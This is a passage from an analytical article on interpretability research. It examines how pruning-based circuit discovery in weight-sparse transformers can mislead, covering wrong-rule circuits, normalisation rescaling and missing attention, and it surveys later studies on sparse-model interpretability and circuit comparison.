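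In the prompts Drori used for pruning on the indirect-object task, the two people always had opposite genders, so a wrong rule gives the same answers as the right one.

| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | him | **her** |

Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 when both people had the same gender. A circuit that could not distinguish the right pronoun from the wrong one would give it a probability of about 0.5, so a probability near 0 means the circuit consistently followed the second rule. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of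 0.81 on the same prompts, so it must mainly use the first rule.

The intact model did somewhat better when the genders differed, at 0.89, so the second rule could play a small part in the model. If it does, pruning may have isolated a minor mechanism instead of inventing one. Either way, someone who ran the search once and got a low loss could have published the wrong account of how the model does the task.

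### How normalisation helps a circuit pass

Drori also identified one way a very small circuit can reach a low loss. With most of the nodes removed, the final normalisation step amplifies whatever remains, which is the rescaling described earlier.

Suppose ten nodes in the intact model each add 1 to the evidence for the right answer, and the normalisation step divides by 5. A circuit keeps only two of these nodes, but the rest of the stream has shrunk so much that the step now divides by 1.

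| | Evidence | Divisor | Evidence after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Circuit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Circuit with the intact model's divisor | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |

The circuit matches the model's output with a fifth of the evidence. To prevent this, Drori froze the normalisation scales, which means running the pruned model with the divisors saved from a run of the intact model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as expected from this explanation.

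However, freezing did not reliably solve the problem of the wrong rule. Circuits found with frozen scales did better on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 residual channels, but worse in a model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests that luck may have played a part, because the 100 runs for each model shared settings from a single tuning search. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle, and that seems correct, since the intact model has to work with its own divisors. But freezing removes only one of the ways a search can exploit the test.

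### How far the critique reaches

The replication differs from OpenAI's work in several ways that could matter.

| | OpenAI | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Eight in most models | Two |
| Nonzero weights | About 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models | 1 in 64 to 1 in 500 |
| Training text | Python code | Simple stories |
| Tasks | 20 choices about code | Two about pronouns, one about punctuation |
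| Value of deleted nodes | Average over pretraining text | Zero |

The last row is the most important. Drori writes that, in hindsight, mean-ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although they would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Zero-ablation may also explain why another node seemed to change roles. This node, in the first layer, was positive on male names in the intact model and negative on female names in the pruned one. It was therefore higher for male names in both models, and only its zero point had moved. This could happen if ablation removed an input that all names share.

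Mean-ablation, like zero-ablation, can produce the missing-attention failure. If we replace all of a head's keys with their average, every position has the same key, so the head attends to all positions equally. A search that uses mean-ablation could also settle on the wrong rule when the prompts fit two rules, because the replacement value doesn't change which rules the prompts fit. Nobody has shown how often either failure happens in OpenAI's models.

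Drori did not run a necessity test like OpenAI's on the pruned circuits. Such a test would have caught only some of these failures.

| Failure | Would a necessity test reveal it? | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense task | No, because the model has no such behaviour to lose | Run the intact model on the task first |
| Missing attention | Probably not, since removing the value nodes would also break the behaviour | Compare attention in the intact and pruned models |
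| Changed roles | Not reliably | Compare each node's activations in the two models |
| Wrong rule | Possibly, if the model can still use the first name | Test prompts on which the rules disagree |

The missing-attention case is the most troubling because such a circuit could pass both tests and still leave out an important step. The checks in the last column need only ordinary runs of the two models, so someone who has already found a circuit has no good reason to skip them.

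Drori also ablated each node alone and checked whether the circuit contained the 20 nodes whose ablation did the most damage. Every circuit examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep the model's activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. A low score may therefore be weak evidence about whether a circuit contains the right computation.

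Drori says the results concern the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether training sparse models is a good idea. That is right about the four failures, but both studies measured circuit size by pruning, so the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits also depends on it. If some circuits are small because the search exploited the test, a better search could shrink or increase the 16-fold advantage. Drori lists repeating the comparison with an improved algorithm as a next step.

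### Replies and later evidence

The paper by Gao and colleagues appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its abstract is unchanged since November 2025. It still includes the claim that the work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor", and it contains no response to the replication. The commenter who disagreed about zeros and means called the demonstration of changed roles and missing attention "very crisp".

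The best new evidence about sparse training comes from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which doesn't use pruning. They tested single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, in a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and in Pythia-70M. They set each weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most in ordinary text, and asked a language model to write short rules for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current token is `import` or `from`.

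They then scored each rule with a small version of the two ablation tests. If a rule is good, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo nearly all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should undo almost none. They excluded rules that apply to more than half of the text. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its best rule also worked reliably on ten new samples of text.

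| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The gap between the sparse and dense models supports the idea that sparse training makes the parts themselves easier to understand. The gap can't come from a search over sets of nodes, because each test removes only one weight. But the absolute numbers are modest, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their rules can also refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early, and no rule about the current token could describe it. The best such rule scored −0.98, while the best rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Their paper uses Drori's models without addressing the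 critique of pruning.

Counting weights alone can make a sparse model look simpler than it is. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied image models that were trained normally and then pruned with existing methods. In models that had lost 70% or 90% of their weights, circuits contained about 3 or 9 times fewer weights than in the dense model, but they made up at least as large a share of the weights that remained. In the main comparison, the pruned models needed slightly larger circuits than the dense one to match the behaviour equally well. This does not refute the result for models trained to be sparse from the start, and Drori found smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks when counting nodes. But the pruning results suggest that reports of circuit size should include the circuit's share of the model as well as the raw count.

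Sparse models are also more useful if their circuits resemble those in dense models. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model together with learned maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They changed a channel in the sparse model so that a double-quoted string looked single-quoted, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a task about whether a line of code should end with a colon. The results show that information about quotation marks carries over between the two models. They are weaker evidence about whether separately trained models use the same circuits, because the training pushed these two models to correspond.

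Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared separately trained models that choose the next step in simple logical proofs. Circuits from a dense model and from one with 75% of its weights at zero shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They shared many more attention heads, but much of that overlap came from a fixed rule for choosing among heads with equal scores. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap sharply. A claim that a sparse and a dense model share a circuit can therefore depend on the tie-breaking rule, which may go unreported.

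The same study contains a good example of a specific necessity test. Some proofs needed one logical rule and others needed a combination. Sheng and Fu ablated the parts of a sparse model that appeared in a combined-rule circuit but in none of the matching single-rule circuits. Accuracy fell on the combined-rule proofs and stayed largely intact on the single-rule ones. Their model was far less sparse than OpenAI's, but the same test could be run on OpenAI's 20 tasks.

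### The four meanings of "controls" in this case

The evidence differs between OpenAI's two main circuits, and between those circuits and the ones in the replication.

| Meaning | String closing | Bracket counting | Circuits in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Supported: the classifier follows the type of mark | Supported: channel 1249 follows nesting depth and the model's errors | Unsupported for the nodes that track the answer only after pruning |
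| Sufficiency | Supported with means and rescaled outputs; unsupported by the stricter standard of causal scrubbing | Supported with means and rescaled outputs; unsupported by the stricter standard of causal scrubbing | Supported with zeros on prompts like those used for pruning; unsupported for many indirect-object circuits on same-gender prompts |
| Necessity | Supported for its own task; specificity untested | Supported for its own task by the general removal test; specificity untested | Untested |
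| Mechanism | Supported for the constant query; untested as a complete account | Supported for averaging, by new errors in the intact model; untested for the parts the short account leaves out | Unsupported where attention disappeared, nodes changed roles or the circuit followed the wrong rule |
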